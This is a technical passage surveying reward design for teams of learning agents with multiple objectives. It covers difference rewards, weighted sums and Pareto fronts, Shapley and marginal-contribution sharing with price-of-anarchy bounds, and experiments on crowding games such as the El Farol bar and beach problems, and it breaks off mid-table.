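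Published experiments differ in whether they scale L, G and D separately or in the same way. Mannion and colleagues gave each reward its own range in their 2018 crowding game. In their power-station simulation, they multiplied emissions by 10 for all three rewards, to bring them to about the same size as cost. With their weights of 0.225 on cost and 0.275 on emissions, a pound of emissions counts as much as about 12 dollars of fuel (10 × 0.275 / 0.225). The 2016 version used weights of 0.45 and 0.55, which give the same exchange rate.

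### Outcomes that no weights select

In the opening example, no weights make Cleaner (cost 70, emissions 30) the best schedule, because a mixture of two other schedules does better on average. Running Middle one day in four and Cleanest on the other three gives an average cost of 70 and average emissions of 25. If emissions have any weight, this mixture has a lower weighted sum than Cleaner. The mixture's sum is an average of the sums for Middle and Cleanest, so at least one of those two must also have a lower sum than Cleaner.

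The same argument applies to every point where the front is *concave*, meaning it bends inward behind a straight line between two other available outcomes. Because D faithfully reproduces a weighted sum, it has the same gap, and better credit assignment can't close it.

Yliniemi (2014), in *Considerations for Multiagent Multi-Objective Systems*, notes that designers don't know the shape of the front until after they have optimised, so those who use a weighted sum may never learn that it misses some trade-offs. Yliniemi's remedy, the Pareto Concavity Elimination Transformation, records the best front found so far and distorts the objective space so that every point on that front has the same weighted sum. A new outcome that no recorded point dominates then scores better than all of them, even if it lies in an inward bend, while a dominated outcome scores worse. The search repeats this as the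 front advances. Because the transformation isn't linear, a designer who combined it with D would again have to decide whether to subtract before or after applying it.

An operator who cares only about long-run averages loses nothing by missing Cleaner, because alternating between Middle and Cleanest costs the same and pollutes less. Rădulescu and colleagues note that, in general, the policies found with weighted sums are enough to build the whole front if mixing them at random is acceptable. But if the law limits emissions to 30 units on any single day, the team can't run Middle at all, and Cleaner becomes the cheapest schedule allowed.

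### Average outcomes and single runs

The operator with a daily limit and the one who cares about averages apply their preferences at different moments. Let u be the operator's *utility function*, another name for a scalarisation. The designer can average the vectors over many runs and then apply u, which gives the *scalarised expected returns*:

u(average of the objective vectors).

Or the designer can apply u to each run and average afterwards, which gives the *expected scalarised returns*:

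average of u(objective vector of each run).

Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate the choice with two commuters. One keeps to a monthly travel budget and wants to be on time at least 75% of the time, so the average across trips matters. The other must never be late, so each trip must be good enough on its own.

The two calculations agree for a weighted sum, but they can reverse a ranking for other utilities. Suppose an operator multiplies the savings on the two objectives, where each saving is 100 minus the objective's value. Alternating daily between Cheap (20, 80) and Cleanest (80, 20) gives average savings of 50 and 50, with a product of 2,500. Running Wasteful (50, 60) every day gives 50 × 40 = 2,000, so alternating looks better. But if the operator calculates the product for each day and then averages the results, Wasteful is better, because Cheap and Cleanest each score only 80 × 20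 = 1,600.

When agents receive a reward at every step, it also matters whether the scores are multiplied before or after they are added up over time. Suppose a team scores (1, 0) in one hour and (0, 1) in the next. The product is 0 in each hour, so the hourly rewards add up to 0, but the product of the two-hour totals is 1. Yliniemi and Tumer's transport robots learned from products calculated at every step, so their reward favoured balance within each step rather than over the whole delivery.

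The choice also limits how well D can work. If the utility applies to each run, subtracting the counterfactual run's utility keeps the reward aligned under the usual conditions. If it applies to averages, no reward calculated from one run alone can capture it exactly, because the value of that run's result depends on what happens in other runs.

According to Rădulescu and colleagues, most multi-objective research in 2019 used the utility of averages, and the difference between this and the average utility of each run had received little attention for teams. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain (2025) developed an approximation method for the average utility of each run. Their experiments showed that its policies can differ substantially from those of alternative methods.

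### Subtracting before or after a ranking

A designer can search for a set of trade-offs and pick one later, instead of choosing weights first. A popular method for this is NSGA-II (Non-dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II). It keeps a population of candidate solutions, favours the better ones and makes altered copies of them. It ranks candidates by which others dominate them, and breaks ties in favour of those in less crowded parts of the objective space, which keeps the set varied.

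Yliniemi, Wilson and Tumer, in *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment in NSGA-II Using Difference Evaluations* (2015), tested what happens when D is added to this method. They simulated 10 rovers exploring 50 points of interest, each of which held one of two types of data. The two objectives were the amounts of each type that the team collected. Since D needs a number to subtract from, they first wrote a formula that puts candidates in the same order as NSGA-II's sorting. They then ran each of three versions 100 times:

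- NSGA-II with the team's scores
- a difference for each objective, followed by NSGA-II
- NSGA-II's value for the team, followed by a difference

Performance was moderate with the team's scores alone and much better when the differences were taken first. In their results section, Yliniemi and colleagues report that the worst case with differences dominated the best case without them. Their abstract and that of the journal version, *Multi-Objective Multiagent Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning and NSGA-II* (Yliniemi and Tumer, 2016), make the weaker claim that the median case did, which is still a large gain.

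Taking the difference last performed very badly. To see why, suppose a team collects (42, 41) with a certain rover and (40, 38) without it, and the only candidate in the population that dominates either result is at (50, 50). Both results then have the same rank. They also get the same tie-breaker score, because it measures the gap between a candidate's neighbours on each side, which doesn't change as the candidate moves between them. NSGA-II's value is therefore the same with and without the rover, so the difference is 0, even though the rover collected 2 units of one type and 3 of the other.

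Yliniemi and colleagues describe the values as a series of perfectly flat plateaus. A single rover rarely moves its team from one plateau to another, so many rovers get zero feedback, including those that improve both objectives. The ranking still works for comparing whole teams, because they can differ by much more than one rover's contribution. If the differences are calculated before the ranking, the rover in the example has the vector (2, 3), which dominates a less useful policy's (1, 2), so NSGA-II ranks it higher.

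Subtracting last was the order that kept the reward aligned for the product. It also does so here, since the reward never falls when the rover raises NSGA-II's value for the team. But one rover hardly ever changes that value, so the reward gives it almost nothing to learn from. In their 2016 abstract, Yliniemi and Tumer conclude that credit assignment matters at least as much as the choice of multi-objective algorithm. The two are hard to weigh separately in the rover experiment, because the same algorithm and the same kind of credit gave both the best and the worst results.

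A later method subtracts last but avoids the plateaus. In *Multi-Objective Credit Assignment for Multiagent Systems*, Thakar, Dixit and Tumer (2024) measure an agent's credit by how much the hypervolume of a set of solutions falls when a default policy replaces that agent's policy in one of the solutions. For example, if replacing station 4's policy turned Middle into Wasteful, the hypervolume of Cheap, Middle and Cleanest would fall from 4,400 to 3,400, so station 4's credit would be 1,000. Hypervolume responds to small improvements, and the designer doesn't have to choose weights beforehand.

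Thakar and colleagues tested this with 10 rovers in an easy and a hard environment, with five runs of each method. The full method clearly beat ordinary NSGA-II in both. A simpler version, which gave every agent the hypervolume of the whole set with nothing subtracted, did considerably better than the full method in the easy environment and slightly worse in the hard one. In 2026 Thakar reported gains of up to 20% for the full method when rewards are sparse.

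The simpler version also beat NSGA-II, although it gave all the agents in a team the same credit. Much of the improvement may therefore come from a change in how both versions build new teams. They build each team one agent at a time rather than splicing two parent teams together, and each agent's policy can come from a different team in the population.

The reference point used to calculate hypervolume also sets an exchange rate between the objectives. With the reference point at (100, 100), Cheap adds 400 to the area covered by Middle and Cleanest, and Middle adds 1,600 to the area covered by Cheap and Cleanest. If the designer moves the reference point to (200, 200), Cheap adds 2,400 and Middle still adds 1,600. Agents that help produce the cheapest schedule then earn far more credit, even though the weights are the same.

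## Dividing a common payoff: what equilibrium analysis shows

As the Wasteful schedule showed, agents that all receive the team score G may settle at an equilibrium that isn't the team's best. The same can happen under the difference reward D. Suppose two power stations can each keep an old schedule or switch to a new one. The table gives G and D for each combination, with the old schedule as the default action.

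| Station 1 | Station 2 | G | D for station 1 | D for station 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Old | New | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| New | Old | 0 | −6 | 0 |
| New | New | 10 | 10 | 10 |

If both stations are on the old schedule, one that switches alone loses 6 under either reward. If both are on the new one, a station that goes back alone loses 10. Both situations are therefore equilibria under G and under D.

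Which equilibrium the stations reach depends on how they start and explore. If station 2 picks the new schedule with probability p, station 1 gains 10p − 6(1 − p) on average by picking it too, which is positive only when p is above 0.375. The threshold is the same for G and D, so D's clearer learning signal doesn't make the bad equilibrium easier to leave.

Game theorists describe the range of equilibria with two ratios. The *price of anarchy* is the team score at the worst equilibrium divided by the best possible score, here 0.6. The *price of stability* is the score at the best equilibrium divided by the best possible score, here 1. Higher is better for both, although some authors invert the ratios. The price of stability is always 1 for aligned rewards. G and D also have the same price of anarchy, which *When Smoothness is Not Enough* (2019) uses to simplify its calculations.

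### Marginal contributions and Shapley shares

In *Distributed Welfare Games*, Marden and Wierman (2013) treat choosing rewards as a design problem, where the goal is a game with desirable properties. One candidate reward is the *marginal contribution*, which is D with "absent" as the default action. Another is the *Shapley value*, which is how much an agent raises the score when it joins the team, averaged over every order in which the agents could join one at a time.

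Suppose three drones are monitoring a wildfire. Drone A watches the north, B watches both the north and the east, and C watches the east. Watching the north is worth 12 and watching the east is worth 6, and a second drone on the same sector adds nothing.

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| A, C, B | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 18 | 0 |
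| C, A, B | 12 | 0 | 6 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| **Shapley share (average)** | 6 | 9 | 3 |
| **Marginal contribution** | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley shares add up to the team's score of 18, but the marginal contributions add up to 0 because any two drones can cover both sectors without the third. Marginal contributions can also add up to more than the team's score, as in the first example, where the two difference rewards for the new schedule total 20 and the team scores only 10.

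Whether the rewards add up to the common payoff matters if they are real money, but when the agents are programs, rewards are only numbers. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, argue that designers of such systems have no reason to impose this requirement and that dropping it allows better performance.

Marginal contributions also take less computation, with one extra evaluation of G per agent. Shapley shares generally require the score of every possible sub-team, which means 512 scores for nine agents and over a billion for thirty, so deep-learning methods that use them have to estimate them. The drones are a special case because splitting each sector's value equally among the drones watching it gives the Shapley shares, which requires only counting the drones in each sector.

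Both rules guarantee at least one *pure* equilibrium, in which no agent randomises. *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria* (Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman, 2014) shows that among rules that share out exactly the total, only generalised, weighted versions of the Shapley value guarantee a pure equilibrium in every game. The guarantee depends on the agents having no costs of their own. *Compensation Design* (2026) finds that when a fixed budget is shared among agents with private costs of taking part, Shapley sharing may have no pure equilibrium.

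### Two fires

In a *coverage problem*, each agent picks from its own list of resources, and the team scores the total value of the resources that at least one agent picks. If *j* agents pick a resource worth *v*, each earns *v* × f(*j*). The designer must choose the sharing rule f before knowing the agents, their options or the values.

With f(1) = 1, marginal contributions set f(*j*) to 0 for two or more agents, because none of them is needed. Equal (Shapley) shares set it to 1/*j*. Gairing (2010), in *Covering Games*, derived a third rule, for use when the number of agents has no known limit:

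f(*j*) = (*j* − 1)! × [e − (1/0! + 1/1! + … + 1/(*j* − 1)!)] / (e − 1).

It gives each agent 0.418 of the value when two share a resource, 0.254 when three do and 0.180 when four do.

Two small cases, each with two drones watching a fire, show how the rules differ. Drone 1 can watch North or East, and drone 2 can watch North or West. North is worth 10 in both fires. In the first fire, East is worth 9 and West 1, so the best score is 19. In the second, East and West are worth 4 each, so the best score is 14.

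| Rule | Reward for each drone if both watch North | First fire: scores at equilibrium | Second fire: scores at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0 | 11 or 19 | 14 |
| Equal shares | 5 | 19 | 10 |
| Gairing's rule | 4.18 | 19 | 10 |

In the first fire, suppose drone 1 is watching North and drone 2 is watching West, for a team score of 11. Under marginal contributions, neither drone gains by moving, because drone 1's reward would drop from 10 to 9 and drone 2's from 1 to 0. Under Gairing's rule, drone 2 moves to North because 4.18 is more than 1. This lowers the team score to 10, so the reward is misaligned. But drone 1 now earns only 4.18 in North, so it moves to East for 9, which raises the team score to 19.

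In the second fire, the same payment for sharing lowers the team's score. Two drones in North earn 4.18 each, and either would earn 4 by leaving, so both stay and the team scores 10. This is the only equilibrium. Under marginal contributions, each would earn nothing while both are in North, so one leaves and the team scores 14.

### The exact bounds

Gairing proved that no sharing rule of this kind can guarantee a price of anarchy above 1 − 1/e, about 0.632, and that the rule above achieves this bound. When all agents have the same options, this is also the best guarantee that any efficient centralised algorithm can give, unless P = NP.

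Ramaswamy and colleagues then found exact formulas for both ratios, for any rule in which f never rises with the number of agents. If at most *k* agents can pick the same resource,

price of anarchy = 1 / (1 + χ), where χ is the largest of *j* f(*j*) − f(*j* + 1) for *j* < *k*, and (*k* − 1) f(*k*);

price of stability = the smallest value of 1 / (1 + (*j* − 1) f(*j*)) for *j* ≤ *k*.

The next table gives the values these formulas approach as *k* grows, along with those for giving every agent the team score.

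| Reward | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | 0.5 | 1 |
| Marginal contribution | 0.5 | 1 |
| Equal shares | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Gairing's rule | 0.632 | 0.632 |

Improving the worst equilibrium beyond 0.5 always costs something at the best one. Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that if a rule guarantees a price of anarchy of α > 1/2, its price of stability is at most

1 / (1 + max over *j* ≤ *k* of (*j* − 1)(*j* − 1)! × [1 − (1/α − 1)(1/1! + 1/2! + … + 1/(*j* − 1)!)]).

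For each achievable α, some rule attains this limit. For α = 0.6, the limit is 0.75, and one rule that attains it gives each of two agents a third of the value and gives three or more agents nothing.

The conflict arises because a reward for sharing can draw agents out of a bad equilibrium, as in the first fire, but can also keep them crowded together, as in the second. Agents with more information can avoid this conflict. Ramaswamy and colleagues let each agent compare the best resource it could cover by itself with the best uncovered resource that a chain of moves by several agents could reach. If the agent's own option is at least as good, it uses marginal contributions; otherwise, it uses Gairing's rule. This gives a price of anarchy of 0.632 for large *k* and a price of stability of 1.

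In the first fire, drone 2 sees that its own best free option is West, worth 1, but that drone 1 could move to East, worth 9. Drone 2 therefore uses Gairing's rule and joins drone 1 in North, and drone 1 leaves for East. In the second fire, each drone's own alternative is as good as any option a chain of moves could reach, so both use marginal contributions and one of them leaves North. The team gets the best score in both fires.

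### When a misaligned reward makes sense

Without that extra information, the better rule depends on how the agents learn. *Are Multiagent Systems Resilient to Communication Failures?* (2017) notes that in games like these, many distributed learning algorithms converge to one particular equilibrium, which is the one with the highest G when rewards are marginal contributions. A designer who can use such an algorithm should keep the aligned reward. If the agents instead stop at the first equilibrium they find, a designer who wants to guard against the worst case may reasonably choose Gairing's rule, even though it sometimes rewards a drone for lowering the score.

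Worst cases can be rare, so such rules should also be tested on ordinary problems. Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in Part I of *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation*, showed how to find the rule with the best price of anarchy by solving a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem that can be solved quickly. In Part II, Paccagnan and Marden (2018) tested such rules on 100,000 random problems in which ten vehicles each chose between two targets. Each vehicle had an 80% chance of success, so a second vehicle on the same target still raised the chance of success there.

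| Rule | Guaranteed price of anarchy | Worst case found |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 0.556 | 0.715 |
| Equal shares | 0.568 | 0.744 |
| Optimised rule | 0.688 | 0.802 |

The optimised rule also did better across most of the distribution. For any ratio up to 0.95, fewer problems fell at or below that ratio under the optimised rule than under either of the other two. This is decent evidence that the gain isn't confined to contrived examples, but the test covered only the worst equilibrium of each problem. It doesn't show how often learning agents would reach that equilibrium, or how the optimised rule affected the best one.

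The advantage also depends on agents seeing one another's choices. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) studies cases where some can't. In coverage problems, if even one agent can't see another's choice, no sharing rule can guarantee more than 0.5. Rewarding each agent with its marginal contribution, calculated from the agents it can see, guarantees 0.5 whenever at least one agent in every pair can see the other. Some combinations of rule and network have no pure equilibrium, and the guarantee doesn't apply to those games.

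The ranking of the rules changes again when agents help one another. Suppose *j* agents on a resource produce *j*² times its value. With ten agents, the formula in Paccagnan and Marden gives equal shares a price of anarchy of 0.1, which is the best possible, and marginal contributions about 0.05. Both guarantees are very weak. Singh and Brown show that a simpler rule, which pays each agent the resource's full value regardless of how many others are there, is also optimal in such problems, no matter what the agents can see.

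### What one score conceals

These theorems assume that each agent chooses once in an unchanging situation, and that the designer knows how the score depends on the number of agents at each resource. A power station that runs for 24 hours violates the first assumption, because its output in one hour limits what it can do in the next. Even in a one-shot game, reaching an equilibrium can take a long time. Gairing showed that finding a pure equilibrium is computationally hard in general when the resource values can be arbitrarily large.

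The theorems also assume a single objective. A weighted sum can serve as that objective, but neither weighted sums nor their ratios can distinguish waste from a wrong balance between objectives. Suppose the designer of the drones puts a weight of 0.9 on protecting houses and 0.1 on protecting forest. In the first fire, North has 10 points of each, East has 10 points of houses and West has 10 points of forest, so their values are 10, 9 and 1, as used above.

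In the bad equilibrium under marginal contributions, the drones protect 10 points of houses and 20 of forest, whereas in the best outcome they protect 20 of houses and 10 of forest. Neither outcome dominates the other, so the bad equilibrium has the wrong balance between houses and forest, even though every reward was aligned and used the designer's exact weights. In the second fire, Gairing's rule produces waste, because two drones in North protect strictly less than one in North and one in West.

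### Learning how to share rewards

*D3C* (Gemp, McKee and colleagues, 2020) lets agents adjust their rewards during training, so the designer doesn't have to derive a rule beforehand. Each agent starts with its own loss (a reward with the sign reversed) and can pass part of it to the others. For instance, agent 1 might minimise 0.9 of its own loss plus 0.3 of agent 2's and 0.5 of agent 3's. The shares of each agent's loss add up to 1, so the team's total loss stays the same. If every agent spreads its loss equally, they all minimise the team's average, which is equivalent to giving everyone G.

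D3C inverts the price of anarchy ratio, so lower is better. Computing it for the whole game is usually intractable, so each agent instead estimates an upper bound from its recent progress. In the reinforcement-learning version, an agent slightly changes how it shares its loss and keeps the change for a random number of training steps. If its loss rises, the agent shifts its shares in the opposite direction.

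Gemp and colleagues tested this on a four-driver version of the earlier shortcut problem, in which adding the shortcut raises the equilibrium journey time from 65 to 80 minutes. With D3C, the drivers' total time came close to the best possible. In a game where two agents collect coins and can hurt each other by taking the other's coins, D3C also brought the total reward close to the best possible, although the agents sometimes went back to taking each other's coins before cooperating again.

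Teams with similar total rewards can divide the work very differently. In Cleanup, five agents eat apples that grow only if someone keeps a river clean. Agents trained directly on the total reward always split into three that ate and two that cleaned. D3C agents earned a similar total, but they took turns and all earned something. They also did better than selfish agents, both individually and as a group.

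D3C fits a designer's goal only if that goal is the sum of the agents' own losses, and the sum depends on the units of each loss. Shilov, Nax and Bolognani (2026), in *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness*, give a two-player game in which tripling one player's payoffs leaves the equilibrium unchanged but raises the inverted price of anarchy from 1.5 to 1.625. They propose multiplying the players' gains over a baseline instead of adding them, which keeps the ratio at 2.25 whatever the units. That suits players whose payoffs have no common scale. A designer who has stated how much each unit of cost and emissions matters already has a common scale, and switching to the product would discard it.

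## Crowding games whose best outcomes are known

The equilibrium results don't show which equilibrium a team of learning agents will reach, or how long it will take. Crowding games are useful for studying both questions. In these games, many agents each pick one of a few places, and a place is worth most to the team when a certain number of agents pick it. The games are simple enough that researchers can calculate the best possible score in advance, and for one of them they have listed the entire Pareto front.

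### A bar with seven nights

In 1999, Wolpert and colleagues tested their theory on a version of the El Farol bar problem, which the economist W. Brian Arthur had introduced five years earlier. Each week, 168 agents choose one of seven nights to visit a bar. A night with *x* visitors is worth

φ(x) = x · e^(−x/6)

and the team score G is the sum over the seven nights. A night's value peaks at six visitors, so the bar has room for 42 agents at its ideal crowd, a quarter of the total. There is only one objective.

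Each agent keeps an estimate of the reward it would get on each night and updates the estimate for the night it just attended. It then picks its next night at random, favouring nights with higher estimates, and the randomness fades over time. Wolpert and colleagues compared three rewards: G itself, an equal share of the night's value (φ(x)/x), and the difference reward D, with "attends no night" as the default action. The other six nights cancel out of D, which leaves φ(x) − φ(x − 1). An agent can therefore compute D from the attendance on its own night alone, whereas G requires the attendance on all seven.

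| Reward | Average team score at week 2,000 | Weeks to converge on the best outcome |
|---|---|---|
| D | 13.05 | about 200 |
| G | 6.01 | 6,500 |
| Equal share | 3.25 | never |

The best possible score is about 13.24, so the teams trained on D had essentially reached it. Teams trained on G did too, but took more than 30 times as long. In a second version, where only one night counted, teams took 1,250 weeks with G, five times as long as with D. When Wolpert and colleagues varied the number of agents in that version, G worked well for small teams and worse for larger ones, while team size hardly affected how well D worked.

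The equal share fails because it leads agents to spread out evenly. Each visitor receives e^(−x/6), which falls with every extra person, so agents leave busy nights for quiet ones until all seven nights have 24 visitors. The team then scores only 3.08.

The difference reward D pushes agents the other way. Suppose attendance is even, with 24 visitors on each night. An agent's difference reward is −0.058, because the night would be better without it. If the agent moves to another night, that night has 25 visitors and the agent's difference reward is −0.052. The agent gains by moving because it does slightly less harm on a night that is already more crowded, so one night's crowd starts to grow while the others shrink.

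In the typical run that Wolpert and colleagues show, this process ended with six agents on each of six nights and the remaining 132 on the seventh. An agent on a quiet night receives +0.034. An agent on the crowded night receives almost exactly 0 and would receive −0.027 if it moved to a quiet night, so no agent moves.

This outcome maximizes G, but it is very unequal. If each visitor's enjoyment is an equal share of the night's value, 36 agents get 0.37 each and 132 get practically nothing. Under an even split, everyone gets 0.018. The average is more than four times higher in the unequal outcome, but most agents are worse off. If the designer treated each agent's enjoyment as a separate objective, neither outcome would dominate the other.

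D did not introduce this inequality. G adds up the value of the nights regardless of who enjoys them, and a reward aligned with G does not account for the distribution either. A designer who cares about fairness has to include it in G.

### Capacity against mixture

Yliniemi and Tumer added a second objective in 2014. In their version, 100 agents choose among seven bars, each with an ideal crowd of five. Seventy agents are of type *m* and 30 of type *f*, and a bar is more enjoyable when the two types are evenly mixed. A bar with *x* agents, of whom M are of type *m* and F of type *f*, scores

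capacity = x · e^(−x/5)

mixture = min(M, F) / (7 × (M + F)).

The team's score on each objective is the sum of the bars' scores. The two objectives conflict only mildly. Scores on both are highest when most of the agents crowd into one bar and leave the other six quiet, so the trade-off depends on how many agents are in each quiet bar. With five in each, the team can score 11.04 on capacity and 0.38 on mixture. With four in each, two of each type, it scores 10.78 and 0.46.

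Yliniemi and Tumer trained teams on L, G and D, and combined the objectives into either a weighted sum or a product. They ran each of the six combinations 30 times for 15,000 episodes. In each episode, every agent chooses one bar.

Teams trained on L did badly with both the sum and the product. L here is the whole value of the agent's own bar rather than an equal share of it, but it still falls once the bar is over capacity. The agents all headed for quiet bars and crowded them, and Yliniemi and Tumer conclude that no amount of further training would have helped. If the agents spread evenly over the seven bars, the capacity score would be about 5.7, roughly half the maximum.

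Teams trained on G improved slowly. With the weighted sum, teams trained on D were close to their final level after 1,500 episodes, a tenth of the training. Every outcome that the L and G teams reached was dominated by one that the D teams reached, so L and G led to worse outcomes, not just different trade-offs.

With the product, D improved only slightly faster than G, possibly because the product of separately rescaled differences can rank an agent's actions differently from the team's own product. Even so, the outcomes of D with the product dominated those of every other method except D with the weighted sum.

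#### Twenty selfish agents

Yliniemi and Tumer then tested whether the teams could cope with a disturbance. After the 15,000 episodes, they erased everything 20 of the agents had learned (14 of type *m* and six of type *f*) and trained those agents on L from then on. The other 80 kept their original reward. All the agents returned to their initial exploration rate (how often they try a random action), and training continued for another 5,000 episodes.

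The best outcomes of the teams trained on G became much worse. With the weighted sum, teams trained on D lost 98.4% less hypervolume than those trained on G. The 2016 journal version by Yliniemi and Tumer repeats this figure. With the product, the D teams did worse only on mixture. D's robustness makes sense because an agent trained on D is affected only by the selfish agents in its own bar, whereas all 20 selfish agents add noise to G.

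The test is less severe than it sounds, because a team with 20 selfish agents can still reach the best capacity score. That score requires 30 agents in the six quiet bars, which are the bars selfish agents prefer. The selfish agents can take 20 of those places, ten other agents can fill the rest, and the remaining 70 can crowd into the seventh bar. With more than 30 selfish agents, the team could no longer reach the best score because they would overcrowd the quiet bars.

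#### One set of weights, many outcomes

The weights seem to have had little influence on the trade-off. Yliniemi and Tumer tried a full range of weights, but found that an even weighting, combined with the agents' ordinary exploration, already spread the outcomes along the front. They attribute this to how much a single agent can change the team's result near the front. One agent that tries a different bar at random moves the team to a different trade-off.

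The compared sets of outcomes contain the best episodes from all 30 runs, including any outcome that the team reached only once. Such a set can show that a reward helps a team avoid waste, but not that a team with equal weights settles on the trade-off those weights imply.

#### Moving a load together

In the transport task from the same 2014 paper, the product of differences did best. Yliniemi and Tumer didn't test L there because all 50 robots push the same load. Teams trained on D again learned quickly, and those using the product were close to their final performance after 500 of the 5,000 time steps. The learning settings affected the results for G much more than those for D. In additional trials, teams trained on D also coped with noisy sensors, noisy motors and failing robots.

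The task is harder to learn than the bar because the load doesn't move until the combined push overcomes static friction. A robot that pushes alone changes only its own effort score, which may be why teams that started with too much weight on saving effort never moved the load. Nobody has listed the best possible outcomes for this task, so the methods can only be compared with one another.

### A beach with a known Pareto front

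The beach game, which dates from 2017, doesn't have that limitation. Mannion and colleagues published a detailed study of it the following year. Each agent is a tourist who starts at a hotel on one of five beach sections in a row. The tourist can stay or move one section left or right, and the episode then ends. The two objectives are almost the same as in the bar. A section with *x* tourists, M of one type and F of the other, scores

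capacity = x · e^(−x/ψ)

mixture = min(M, F) / (5 × (M + F))

where ψ is the section's ideal crowd. The smaller of the two games has 50 tourists and ψ = 3, and the larger has 100 tourists and ψ = 5. In both, 70% of the tourists are of one type. Mannion and colleagues calculated both team scores for every possible distribution of tourists and removed the dominated ones, which left 12 outcomes on the front of the smaller game and 19 on that of the larger.

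About half of the tourists start on the second section and half on the fourth, so the middle section is the only one that everyone can reach. It is therefore the best section to overcrowd. In the larger game, the capacity score is highest with five tourists on each of the four outer sections and 80 in the middle.

Mannion and colleagues rescaled both objectives to run from roughly 0 to 1, gave each a weight of 0.5, and trained teams on L, G and D. They also tested G with two potential-based shaping bonuses. The "Middle" bonus encouraged everyone to go to the middle section. The "Spread" bonus assigned a fifth of the tourists to each section, nearly the opposite of what the front requires. They ran each method 50 times, for 10,000 episodes per run. The table gives the average hypervolume over the runs, as a percentage of the true front's.

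| Reward | Smaller game: outcomes found (of 12) | Smaller game: hypervolume | Larger game: outcomes found (of 19) | Larger game: hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 99.7% | 16 | 99.3% |
| G + Middle | 10 | 92.2% | 0 | 85.2% |
| G + Spread | 1 | 73.5% | 0 | 58.8% |
| G | 0 | 72.1% | 0 | 64.5% |
| Random moves | 0 | 69.5% | 0 | 48.1% |
| L | 0 | 60.0% | 0 | 57.9% |

Teams trained on D found nearly the whole front in both games. Teams trained on L or G found none of it. In the smaller game, G was barely better than moving at random, while L was worse. The best outcomes from D and from G with the Middle bonus dominated everything the L and G teams found.

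Counting exact matches can make a method look worse than it is. In the larger game, G with the Middle bonus found none of the 19 outcomes, but the best outcomes from all its runs combined covered 97% of the true front's hypervolume. The best outcomes from plain G covered only 74%.

#### Good and bad hints

The Middle bonus helped greatly in both games. The Spread bonus had little effect in the smaller game and was harmful in the larger one. Mannion and colleagues conclude that a well-chosen potential improves learning and a poor one can damage it. They also take the results as support for the theorem that shaping preserves the Pareto front.

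That second conclusion doesn't follow, because Grześ's condition requires the potential of the final state to be zero. A tourist makes only one move in this game, so the section it moves to is the final state. If that section's potential were zero, the bonus would be the same for every move and could not affect the tourist's choice. The Middle bonus did change behaviour, so it must have broken the condition. Under the published formula, it gave a tourist 0.9 for moving to the middle, while the team score lay between 0 and 1.

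The learning curves fit this explanation. Mannion and colleagues report that most tourists trained with the Middle bonus, a strong hint that D did not need, soon learned to go to the middle. Random exploration then helped by sending a few of them to the outer sections, but fewer strayed as exploration faded. The good outcomes may therefore owe more to the hint combined with random moves than to the team learning the right distribution.

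#### How a team can find outcomes that its weights don't favour

Every team in the table used equal weights, and a weighted sum with fixed weights normally has a single best outcome on the front. Yet teams trained on D found all 12 outcomes in the smaller game. A check of the published coordinates shows that three of those 12 lie where the front bends inward, so no weights would make them the best choice.

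Exploration can account for much of this. The tourists chose a random move 5% of the time at first and just under 2% by the end. In the smaller game, this caused an average of one or two departures from learned behaviour per episode early in training and fewer than one by the end. Even so few departures can produce many outcomes, because the count includes any outcome that a team reached at least once in 500,000 episodes. As in the two-objective bar, a high count is strong evidence against waste but weak evidence about balance.

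In the larger game, the three outcomes the D teams missed can be identified as those with the highest mixture and lowest capacity, which leave only two tourists on at least two of the four outer sections. The hypervolume of the teams' best set is 0.0177 below the true front's, which is exactly the area these three outcomes contribute. Mannion, Duggan and Howley (2017), in *A Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Transformations in Multi-Objective Stochastic Games*, suggest that combining D with a more sophisticated scalarisation might cover more of the front. A weighted sum could also find these three outcomes in principle, but only if it weighted one unit of mixture more heavily than 400 units of capacity.

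#### Repeat tests

Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) repeated both beach experiments with L and G in *MOMAland*, a collection of test environments. G again led to better results. The teams also scored higher early on, while still exploring, than they did later. The agents came across good distributions by chance but couldn't keep them. This repeat isn't fully independent, since Mannion is one of its authors, and it didn't include D.

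Felten and colleagues criticise two features of the original game. It rewards tourists at every step of an episode, so the Pareto front changes with the episode's length. The new version rewards them only at the last step. This problem didn't affect the 2018 experiments, whose episodes had just one step. Felten and colleagues also argue that dividing each section's mixture score by the number of sections weakens the local signal. In the 2018 experiments, the rescaling cancelled that division.

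*Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Rădulescu, Vrancx and Nowé, 2017) tested a single-objective version with 100 agents and six sections, each with an ideal crowd of six. The best outcome puts 70 agents on one section and six on each of the others, for a score of 11.04. D was among the best methods, well ahead of L and G.

D shared first place with some versions of *resource abstraction*, a method that puts sections into groups and penalises an agent on an overcrowded section according to how crowded that section's whole group is. The penalty for starting to overcrowd a section is about 2 if the section is alone in its group and about 11 if it is in a group of five, so agents tend to crowd a section that is on its own. The versions with such a section matched D, and the others did worse, though still better than L and G.

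So the designer has to know before choosing the groups that one section should be sacrificed. Similarly, the Middle bonus requires knowing which section to sacrifice. An earlier paper had reported that resource abstraction outperformed D, but Rădulescu and colleagues could not confirm this. They also built a road network in which routes share segments, and D captured the effects of crowding better than resource abstraction in that network.

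### What one unit of mixture was worth

Mannion and colleagues rescaled L, G and D each by its own range, so equal weights meant a different trade-off for each reward in the beach game. The following exchange rates are not in the 2018 paper, but they can be calculated from its scaling constants by dividing the range of capacity by the range of mixture.

| Game | Reward | Range of capacity | Range of mixture | Units of capacity worth one unit of mixture |
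|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | L | 1.105 | 0.101 | 10.9 |
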